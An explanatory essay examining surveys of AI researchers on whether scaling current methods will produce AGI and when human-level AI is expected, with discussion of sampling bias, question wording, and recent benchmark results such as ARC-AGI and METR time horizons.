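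Those two answers cover a wide range of opinion, because someone who gives scaling a 40 percent chance can call it unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the respondents gave it a 30 percent chance, 26 percent gave it a 5 percent chance, and 24 percent gave it a 60 percent chance. AAAI would have reported the same result, although the average respondent in this hypothetical case gave scaling a 31 percent chance of producing AGI. The result is therefore compatible with a good deal of uncertainty. The other 24 percent in the actual survey did not necessarily think scaling would work, since some of them may have been undecided.

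The other AGI questions were about what researchers wanted, not what they expected. Asked about priorities, 77 per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23 per cent preferred pursuing AGI directly. TechSpot reported that 82 per cent wanted AGI to be publicly owned even if a private company developed it, and that 70 per cent opposed halting AGI research until there were full safety mechanisms. These answers are not further evidence of doubt about scaling, because a researcher who expected AGI next year might be especially keen to manage its risks first.

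The survey's result on symbolic methods is more relevant to the dispute. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need for human-level reasoning, and 61.8 per cent of respondents said at least half, including 24.8 per cent who said at least three-quarters. The other 38.2 per cent said a quarter or less. Marcus could reasonably count this as support, but nobody has defined a unit for measuring how symbolic a system is. A language model that writes a short program and runs it could be 5 per cent symbolic or 95 per cent, depending on whether one measures the program's share of the computing power or its share of the problem solving. Respondents also defined reasoning fairly loosely, with only 23.7 per cent saying that it had to involve a formal system and solver.

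### What "current AI approaches" means

Many news stories changed the wording of the question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "current AI approaches" with "large language models". A caption to one reprint of Barfield's article did the same, although the article itself kept closer to AAAI's words. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* referred to language models in the headline but to existing AI systems in the text. In an article for IBM, Rossi's employer, Brodsky wrote that most of the researchers thought deep learning alone would not be enough.

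Whether the change matters depends on how respondents understood the phrase. If they took it to cover everything researchers now do, including robotics and reinforcement learning, then anyone who doubted that scaling all of it would produce AGI must also have doubted that scaling language models alone would. At least 76 per cent would then doubt that scaling language models will lead to AGI, and Live Science's version may have understated that doubt.

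But respondents could also have taken the phrase to mean larger models and more text, which is what many people meant by scaling in 2024. Someone who read it that way could answer "very unlikely" and still expect broad scaling to reach AGI. The word "current" is also ambiguous. The case for scaling in Sarma and colleagues allows for small changes to the architecture. A strict reader who accepted that case might still decide that scaling *current* approaches was unlikely to be enough, and so be among the 76 per cent while agreeing with Amodei about almost everything.

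The report's chapter on hype, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, chaired by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology roboticist Rodney Brooks, warns against this kind of vagueness. It cites Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare talk of "AI" to a language whose only word for bicycles, rockets and nuclear submarines is "vehicle". Almost any general statement about vehicles would be false for most of them. The phrase "current AI approaches" is only slightly more specific than "AI".

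Some headlines went beyond what AAAI had asked. Live Science called current models a "dead end", and Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* used the same phrase in its headline, although it quoted the question accurately. A method can be insufficient without being a dead end. Hassabis, for example, thinks AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, but he is unlikely to advise Google to abandon its language models. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the view to "a panel of hundreds", confusing the 24 authors with the survey's respondents. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, apparently about the same survey, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the answers on risk and on halting research.

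### How many people answered

AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 per cent chose reasoning, 36 per cent chose perception versus reality, and 31 per cent chose embodied AI (AI with a body, such as a robot). The percentage who chose AGI does not seem to have been published. Live Science was therefore wrong to say that 76 per cent of 475 researchers doubted scaling. The 76 per cent is a share of only those who chose the AGI questions.

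AAAI also doesn't say what share of respondents answered the ethics and safety questions, but about 160 people, or 34 per cent of the total, probably answered most of them. The reported percentages include 58.75, 49.38 and 71.88, which match 94, 79 and 115 people out of 160. The same calculation doesn't work for the AGI questions because their percentages are whole numbers, which fit too many possible totals.

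If a third of respondents chose the AGI questions, about 158 people answered them. For a random sample of that size, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.76 × 0.24/158) = 0.034

Here p is the share who doubted scaling and n is the number who answered. The usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or 6.7 percentage points, which gives a range of about 69 to 83 per cent. If all 475 had answered, the margin would be 3.8 points. With either margin, it is implausible that only a minority doubted scaling and that the 76 per cent result was due to chance.

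The larger problem is that the sample was not random, because respondents chose whether to answer the AGI questions. Suppose that 285 of the 475 respondents, or 60 per cent, doubted scaling. If 120 of them (42 per cent) and 38 of the other 190 (20 per cent) chose the AGI questions, AAAI would have found that 76 per cent of 158 people doubted scaling. The table shows how the true share among all 475 depends on which group was keener to answer.

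| Who was likelier to choose the AGI questions | Share of all 475 who doubted scaling, if 76% of those answering did |
|---|---|
| Doubters, three times as likely | 51% |
| Doubters, twice as likely | 61% |
| Both groups equally likely | 76% |
| The others, twice as likely | 86% |
| The others, three times as likely | 90% |

Nobody knows which row is closest. People annoyed by talk of AGI may have chosen those questions to say so, but people who work towards AGI also had a reason to choose them. A bigger survey with the same design would only have measured the opinions of this self-selected group more precisely. AAAI warned of this bias in its chapters on embodied AI and perception.

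Where researchers choose to work also affected who was surveyed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge University, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to work for the companies. A survey that is two-thirds academic will tend to miss them. If the 158 people who answered the AGI questions were the same mix as the whole survey, about 30 came from corporate research, and probably only a few of those from the laboratories that train the largest models. The 76 per cent figure is reasonable evidence that doubt was common among academics who follow AAAI, but it would be a poor estimate of opinion among everyone who builds AI.

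### What respondents thought about hype

About 171 people answered the questions on perception. Of those who responded to the statement that the current perception of AI's capabilities "matches the reality of AI research and development", 79 per cent disagreed, including 32 per cent who strongly disagreed. The statement does not specify whose perception it means or whether that perception is too high or too low, so someone who thought the public underestimated AI should also have disagreed. Brooks's chapter takes the answers to mean that perception was overblown, which is probably what most respondents meant, given how the chapter presents the subject.

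According to the chapter, 90 per cent of respondents to a follow-up question agreed that the mismatch was hindering research, including 74 per cent who thought that hype was driving the direction of research. This result is weaker than it looks, because the question, "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?", was worded as if it were. To counter hype, 78 per cent supported a community project to check claims about AI, and 87 per cent supported one to educate the press, investors and the public about the variety of AI techniques. The chapter reports 59 per cent support for a public record of predictions about AI, to be checked regularly, but its figures for "agree" and "strongly agree" add up to 69, so one of the numbers must be wrong.

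O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked thousands of AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. They could raise any subject, and about 5 per cent gave an answer about hype. The share was 10 per cent among those who did not think AGI was inevitable and 2 per cent among those who did. The two surveys don't contradict each other, since a person can find AI overhyped and worry more about something else. But people who doubt AGI seem more likely to care about hype, so Brooks's questions may well have attracted more than their share of doubters.

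### Has anyone asked again?

No one seems to have published a repeat of AAAI's survey question about scaling. AAAI followed up its report with video discussions. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presents one on AGI, in which Rossi questioned three members of the panel, and AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026) presents another on perception and reality.

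The survey's answers may be out of date. When AAAI's respondents filled in the questionnaire, models trained to reason at length were at most a few months old, and respondents had not seen later results, such as GPT-6 Astra working out the rules of unfamiliar games. Some may since have changed their minds, while others may think that such results came from new methods rather than scaling and would give the same answer today. Even an exact repeat of the survey would be hard to compare with the original, because "current AI approaches" now includes methods that were new or did not exist in 2024.

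The closest thing to an update of the survey is a report from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which asks a small panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes the November 2026 edition, by 12 experts under Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford. They credit scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but think it is running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the largest models costs too much. They expect progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. Giving models more time to reason is a kind of broad scaling, so the panel is mostly rejecting narrow scaling. Its view is not independent of the AAAI report, because Wooldridge also sat on that report's panel and another member, Peter Norvig, contributed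 to its chapter on AGI.

Opinion may have shifted more on whether to slow down. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AAAI's survey, 70 per cent had opposed a halt. The two results are closer than they appear, because a person can support slowing down and still oppose stopping.

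In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom also surveyed researchers about methods, asking which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI and letting them choose several. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports the results. Cognitive science came first with 47.9 per cent. Artificial neural networks had 39.6 per cent, faster hardware 37.3 per cent and large datasets 35.5 per cent. Language models came from combining those last three. The respondents were not necessarily wrong, as AGI may yet need cognitive science, but they gave little sign of knowing which approaches would dominate the next decade. That is a reason not to treat a majority view about methods as settled, in 2025 or now.

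### What the 76 per cent implies about dates

AAAI's question didn't mention a date. Hassabis could have answered "unlikely" because he thinks something is still missing, even though he expects AGI in two to three years. Someone else could have answered "likely" while expecting the necessary computing power to be half a century away. The result therefore cannot show that most researchers think AGI is far away. Surveys that collect date estimates are much better evidence of what researchers think about timing.

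Researchers can doubt scaling and still expect AGI. In a separate survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI is inevitable, and 51 per cent agreed, 24 per cent disagreed and 25 per cent chose neither. They published this in March 2026 but collected the answers in June and July 2024, so their result is probably older than AAAI's. They invited 99,516 published researchers and analysed 4,260 replies (4.3 per cent), and they assume some self-selection. They did not define AGI. If both surveys were nevertheless accurate for the same group of researchers, at least 27 per cent of that group would believe both that AGI is inevitable and that scaling current approaches is unlikely to produce it, because 51 and 76 add up to 27 more than 100.

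## When researchers expect human-level AI

Researchers' estimates of when human-level AI will arrive depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers about when machines could outperform people at everything. The estimate was 2047 with one wording and 2116 with another.

### One survey, two dates

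In October 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues for AI research. One venue was AAAI's conference, so they probably reached some of the people who later answered AAAI's questionnaire. About 15 per cent of the 18,459 people with working email addresses took part, for $50 each. To keep the survey short, the team put most questions to only a random selection of respondents.

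The 2047 estimate is for HLMI in the strict sense, which covers every task that people do. Respondents had to judge when it would be feasible, whether or not companies adopted it. They could ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and had to assume that no major disruption would hold science back. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves of 1,714 people. The average probability of HLMI reached 10 per cent in 2027 and 50 per cent in 2047.

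Because 2047 comes from an averaged curve, it isn't necessarily the date a typical researcher had in mind. If half of them were sure that HLMI would arrive in 2035 and half were sure that it would arrive in 2100, the curve would stay at 50 per cent for the 65 years in between, although nobody had predicted any of those years. The real answers varied widely but didn't split neatly into two groups. Taken together, researchers in 2023 also gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, which is about Amodei's date for a less demanding kind of AI.

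The 2116 date came from a question about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace's team had asked both questions in two earlier rounds of the survey.

| Year of survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of full automation | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
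| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became famous, the predicted date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the predicted date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The size of the second change is very uncertain because only 202 people answered the full automation question in 2022. In a comparison using only one form of the question, the 95 per cent range for that change was 13 to 62 years.

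Researchers' near-term forecasts changed much less. In both years, the team also asked when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song, and those dates moved earlier by only one year on average. Respondents may have decided in 2023 that little difficult work would remain once AI could do such tasks. Or their distant dates may have reflected a general impression of how fast the field was moving, which one exciting year could easily change.

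### Why the dates are 69 years apart

Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people (HLMI) could also do every job. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than HLMI. In the 2023 survey, however, respondents put it 69 years later, and the gap was even larger in earlier rounds.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they point to two differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all 69 years unless respondents thought a very long interruption was likely.

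The other difference seems more important. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, which includes their own, followed by science and healthcare. They were therefore already thinking about the hardest case when they gave their date. Someone who reads "every task" without this preparation may picture a long list of short, well-defined assignments and forget the parts of a job that nobody writes down.

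Averaging the curves may widen the gap further. Suppose a fifth of respondents think of an occupation they believe machines will never take over. The averaged curve then cannot reach 50 per cent until the other four-fifths reach an average of 62.5 per cent. A modest number of such respondents can push the date back by decades.

The team calculated a third date from respondents' estimates of how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it. For example, if someone had seen 40 per cent of the distance covered in 10 years, the remaining 60 per cent would take another 15 at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, or 2042. This somewhat supports the earlier of the two main dates, although human-level performance in one area is much less than machines doing everything.

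Even the HLMI date depends on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers put the 50 per cent date at 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's put it at 2057, 34 years away. Because the team assigned the two versions of the question at random, the wording almost certainly caused the difference.

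Changing the wording of the question therefore moved the predicted date more than the remarkable progress between the 2022 and 2023 surveys did. The shift between those years was still real, because the team used both wordings each time. But a ten-year difference between two surveys that asked different questions is very weak evidence that their respondents disagree.

### Who answered

Low response rates are a problem if people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to reply. Grace, who leads the survey, answers this and other criticisms in the *FAQ* of her research group, AI Impacts. She notes that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end. The response rate was also well above the 4 per cent that O'Donovan and colleagues achieved. Surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically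 get about 10 per cent.

Much of her reply is about another well-known result, that the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. The median was the same among respondents who had barely thought about AI's social impact, so people strongly worried about AI cannot have produced it. She doesn't offer the same check for the HLMI date. However, only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and neither seniority nor citation count significantly affected their predicted dates.

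The clearest known bias in the forecast dates is regional. Researchers in Asia were 16 per cent less likely than average to respond, and those who took their first degree there expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than everyone else. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

The survey's age is now the bigger limitation, because respondents had not seen a model trained to reason at length, let alone one that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Claude did in November 2026. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and describes its results as "coming soon".

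### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has questioned the same people repeatedly since June 2025, which keeps their answers current. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also questions 60 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and about 1,400 members of the public.

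The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and offers prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three rounds, compared with an estimated 16 minutes for Grace's survey. But taking part is a large commitment, and only 280 of the 4,013 candidates the institute found through its main lists (7 per cent) joined.

In the first round, the institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. In the "slow" one, AI is a useful assistant but has not transformed anything. Murphy and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance of being the closest match to reality and the slow one a 28 per cent chance.

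The institute had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, noticed that the answers were therefore not probabilities. An expert who was certain that 23 per cent of panelists would choose "rapid" should have answered 23, but so should one with very different beliefs about AI, who saw a 23 per cent chance that every panelist would choose it and a 77 per cent chance that none would. The readers also objected that summaries made the rapid scenario sound like a prediction that every detail would come true, when it only had to be closer to what happened than the other two scenarios.

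The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report. Since 25 November 2025, its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, has said that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The figure still suggests that few of the experts shared the company leaders' expectations, although it is not the probability they assigned to very fast progress. Anyone confident that Amodei was right should have predicted that most of the panel would choose "rapid", but three-quarters of the experts answered 30 per cent or less.

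### A date for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

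The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

The date of 2050 is easy to misread, because it leaves out the 20 per cent chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. Including that chance gives:

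- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20 per cent
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40 per cent
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60 per cent

The overall chance passes 50 per cent in about 2057, halfway between the last two dates. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it shows that the typical expert on this panel saw no better than an even chance of AGI by 2050.

The panel's date is surprisingly late. Its definition of AGI excludes physical work, which HLMI includes, and the panel had seen two and a half more years of progress than Grace's respondents, so one would expect it to give an earlier date than they did. Other parts of the panel's definition are more demanding, though. The system must be on sale and must beat very good professionals rather than ordinary ones, and falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay the date. Most of the panel must then agree that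 all this has happened. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that researchers give later dates than company leaders only because they are thinking about robots.

The panel's forecasts of AI's impact have risen slightly. In both 2025 and 2026, the institute asked panelists to rate AI's impact by 2040 against that of past technologies, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the average expert's rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters now give a slightly earlier date for AGI than experts do, whereas in the first rounds they usually expected less progress where the two groups differed.

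Forecasts have moved faster on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions. Grace and colleagues note that its median date for AGI went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Metaculus uses yet another definition of AGI, and its users choose to take part because they enjoy forecasting.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

Employees of the leading AI companies are hard to find in any of these samples. In August 2026, Anthropic surveyed its own employees and the public. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 91 per cent of responding staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults.

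Over half of staff also thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work, while only 5 per cent of US workers thought so about theirs. The gap is partly due to differences between their jobs, since much of the work at Anthropic is programming, which AI already does well. A nurse who gave a low figure and a programmer who gave a high one might agree about what AI will be able to do.

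Experience with AI tools probably matters too. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26 per cent said it cut the time for a task by at least three-quarters, compared with 59 per cent of Anthropic staff. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, and disagreed mostly about how much further it will advance by 2030. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

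The results show that confidence at Anthropic extends well beyond its chief executive. The survey compares Anthropic employees with the general public, so it is less informative about the dispute between companies and academics. Its main findings also don't include a date for AGI or address whether scaling would be enough to reach it. A Nobel-level discovery is a high standard, but a system could make one in mathematics or chemistry and still be unable to run a small office. Since people who expect a great deal from AI are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, the survey can't show whether working there changed anyone's mind.

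### Do industry and academic researchers disagree?

If the dispute were really between companies and universities, surveys that include both should show a clear difference. The published comparisons mostly do not.

| Source | Groups compared | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Industry and academic researchers | Chance that HLMI turns out extremely well | 12.75% and 10% |
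| Grace and colleagues | Industry and academic researchers | Chance that HLMI turns out extremely badly | 5% and 5% |
| *Introducing LEAP* | Computer scientists, industry, economists and policy specialists | Forecasts of AI progress, in 408 paired comparisons | 32 significant differences |
| Sacher and colleagues | Anthropic staff and US adults | Nobel-level discovery possible by 2030 | 91% and 39% |

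None of these rows compares dates for human-level AI. Grace and colleagues checked whether the personal details they collected, including employer, were related to views about when HLMI would arrive or how it would turn out. Most were not, and the exceptions they describe concern sex and region. The institute's summary of its AGI question does not break down the answers by employer.

The institute concludes from its 408 comparisons that the four kinds of expert make largely the same predictions. With a 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about 20 significant differences, so the 32 it found are somewhat more than expected. But the same people appear in many of the comparisons, so one unusual group could account for several of the differences. Any real differences between the groups are probably small compared with the disagreement within each group. In 2025, the institute asked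 whether AI would help to solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. A quarter of all the experts gave a chance above 81 per cent, and another quarter gave one below 30 per cent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, settled the question in 2026.

These findings are much weaker evidence of opinion at the laboratories that build the largest models. Only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Industry candidates were also the least likely to join the panel, at 3.5 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent of computer scientists and 10.9 per cent of policy specialists. In Grace's survey, too, people from industry were only 61 per cent as common among respondents as among those who did not reply.

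Murphy and colleagues tried to correct for this. Staff of the top laboratories, defined more broadly than those five companies, made up 18 per cent of the people invited but 8 per cent of respondents. The team gave laboratory staff's answers about twice as much weight, and the results barely changed. This is only weak evidence that laboratory staff agreed with the other respondents. If their answers had been 20 percentage points higher, doubling their weight would have raised the overall average by only 1.6 points.

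The evidence therefore fits two possibilities. Employees of the leading laboratories may hold much the same range of views as other researchers, with their chief executives as outliers. Or those employees may agree with their chief executives, as the Anthropic survey suggests, while the rest of the industry holds roughly the same views as academics. The second seems more likely, but nobody can be confident about it until someone asks laboratory staff and academics the same question with a specific date.

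### Doubting scaling and still giving a date

Doubt about scaling is compatible with expecting AGI within a few decades, and a simple formula shows how far the two beliefs can be combined:

P = s × a + (1 − s) × b

- P is the probability of AGI by some date.
- s is the probability that scaling current approaches is enough to produce it.
- a is the probability of AGI by that date if scaling is enough.
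- b is the probability of AGI by that date if it is not, so that somebody has to find a new method first.

A researcher might give scaling a 20 per cent chance of being enough for AGI. She might also see a 90 per cent chance of AGI by 2047 if scaling is enough, and a 40 per cent chance if it is not. Her overall probability would then be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50 per cent. She would be among the 76 per cent who doubted scaling, and her date would match the one from Grace's survey. Most of her 50 per cent comes from the chance that researchers find a new method, which they have more than 20 years to do.

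Researchers can believe that cheap computing drove the last decade of AI progress and still think the next decade will need something else as well. Grace and colleagues asked what would have happened over the previous decade if each of five inputs to AI research had been halved. Respondents thought that a slower fall in the cost of computing would have held the field back more than less funding, less work on datasets, less effort from researchers or less progress in algorithms. Many answered that halving an input would have made no difference or stopped all progress, so some had probably misunderstood the question.

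Expecting AGI while doubting that scaling will produce it becomes harder to defend as the predicted date gets closer. A researcher who gives scaling a 10 per cent chance of success but sees a 50 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2029 must think there is at least a 44 per cent chance that somebody will find the missing method and turn it into a working system in about three years. Hassabis, who thinks the leading laboratories can already see what is missing, holds a similar view.

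## Whether the abilities said to be missing have appeared

Skeptics named particular abilities that language models lacked. Several of these appeared in the newest models during 2026, whatever methods produced them. Others, such as learning a job over months and doing housework, are still weak or missing.

### Unfamiliar puzzles and games

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's coloured-grid test, combine several interacting rules. A puzzle might require the solver to recolour each shape by its number of holes, but only if the shape touches a border. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

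The missing 4.2 per cent doesn't mean that people are still ahead. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle and at least two of them solved it. A puzzle could therefore pass this check even if eight out of ten people failed it. The check shows that people can solve the puzzles without training, but a typical person would probably not solve all of them.

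ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with 135 simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Scores depend on both finishing and using few actions, so a player who wins with many actions earns little. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, every leading model scored under 1 per cent.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports three common kinds of failure in replays of the games. Models identified which action had caused a change but drew no general rule from it. They treated a new game as a familiar one from their training data, as Marcus would have predicted. They also sometimes finished a level without learning what had worked and then got stuck on a later one, a failure Sutton would have predicted.

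Four months later, the scores looked completely different.

| Model | Date | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | – |

The two set-ups differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. In the adapted one, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard set-up, and a skeptic can fairly say that GPT-6.2 Astra does not yet do so. But human players remember their unwritten thoughts between moves, so the adapted set-up is arguably the fairer comparison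 with people.

In that set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the typical person, but it cost much more per game. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 and covered only some of the 135 games, so it cost more than $139 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted.

Chollet reviewed ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-6 Astra before publication, so it is a reasonable guide to his response. ARC Prize called the result "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" and granted that Astra had done what ARC-AGI-3 was built to test, which was to work out how an unfamiliar world behaves and reach goals in it without instructions. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the test, before any model did well, that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it is hard to accuse Chollet of changing his standard afterward. His remaining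 doubt is about open-ended situations, where nobody has fixed the rules or the goal in advance, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test.

### Original discovery

In a March 2025 podcast interview, LeCun made one of the skeptics' clearest claims about what scaling could not do. He said that using a scaled-up language model might feel like having a PhD at one's side, but that the model would be a system with a gigantic memory, "not a system that can invent solutions to new problems".

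On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs that make it equal zero) lie on a single line, apart from a set that mathematicians already understood. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. If they do lie on that line, the number of primes below any limit stays very close to a simple estimate.

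The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, too many for a person to read carefully. Lean's kernel, a small program that many people have inspected, checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Mathematicians then only need to confirm that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. The Lean community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, described his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). His checks confirmed both the original proof and a 76,000-line version from November 25. They also confirmed that the proof covers a more general hypothesis about a family of related functions.

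Alpöge's share of the work is harder to measure. He guided the approach, for several months according to Marcus, and has said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This suggests that he contributed most at the start, when a mathematician decides which of many possible routes is worth trying. It doesn't show how many of the central ideas were Claude's, or whether Claude could have found a route alone.

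LeCun's claim fails even if Alpöge contributed a good deal to the solution. The problem had been open for 167 years, so Claude could not have retrieved the solution from memory, and by Alpöge's account it did much of the work of finding one. High scores on mathematics tests are weaker evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The people who set those problems already knew the answers, so the score shows how difficult a problem the model can solve but not whether it can find something nobody knows.

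Mathematics is also the field where a machine can most easily check a discovery. A biologist with a new theory has to wait for experiments, and a historian may never get a decisive answer. So although the proof refutes the claim that language models cannot invent, it does little to weaken Marcus's narrower point about checkable fields.

### Long tasks

To measure time horizons, METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

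P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

- P is the chance that the model completes a task.
- t is how long the task takes a skilled person.
- h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, P is 50 per cent.
- k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A model's 50 per cent horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is a poor guide to what it can do reliably. In METR's original 2025 paper, the task length at which models succeeded 80 per cent of the time was about a fifth of their 50 per cent horizon, which makes k, the steepness of the success curve, roughly 0.86. With that value, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of 5.4 hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about eight minutes. The eight-minute figure is purely an extrapolation of the curve. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because it would need many more tasks,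 and very short ones, to measure them.

In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. An increase from one hour to 27 in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, but the two measurements aren't strictly comparable because the 27-hour figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks.

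METR's own researchers have warned repeatedly about reading too much into such figures:

- **Meaning.** The horizon is not how long a model can work unsupervised. METR (2026) explained in January that it is the amount of human labour a model can replace half the time, and that models usually finish much faster than people.
- **Precision.** METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent range from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.
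- **Long tasks.** In another January update, METR (2026) said that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.
- **Choice of tasks.** METR (2026) noted in March that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that which ones it included made a very large difference.
- **Realism.** METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls its tasks "cleaner" than real work, which usually involves other people and goals that no program can score. Models did worse on messier tasks.

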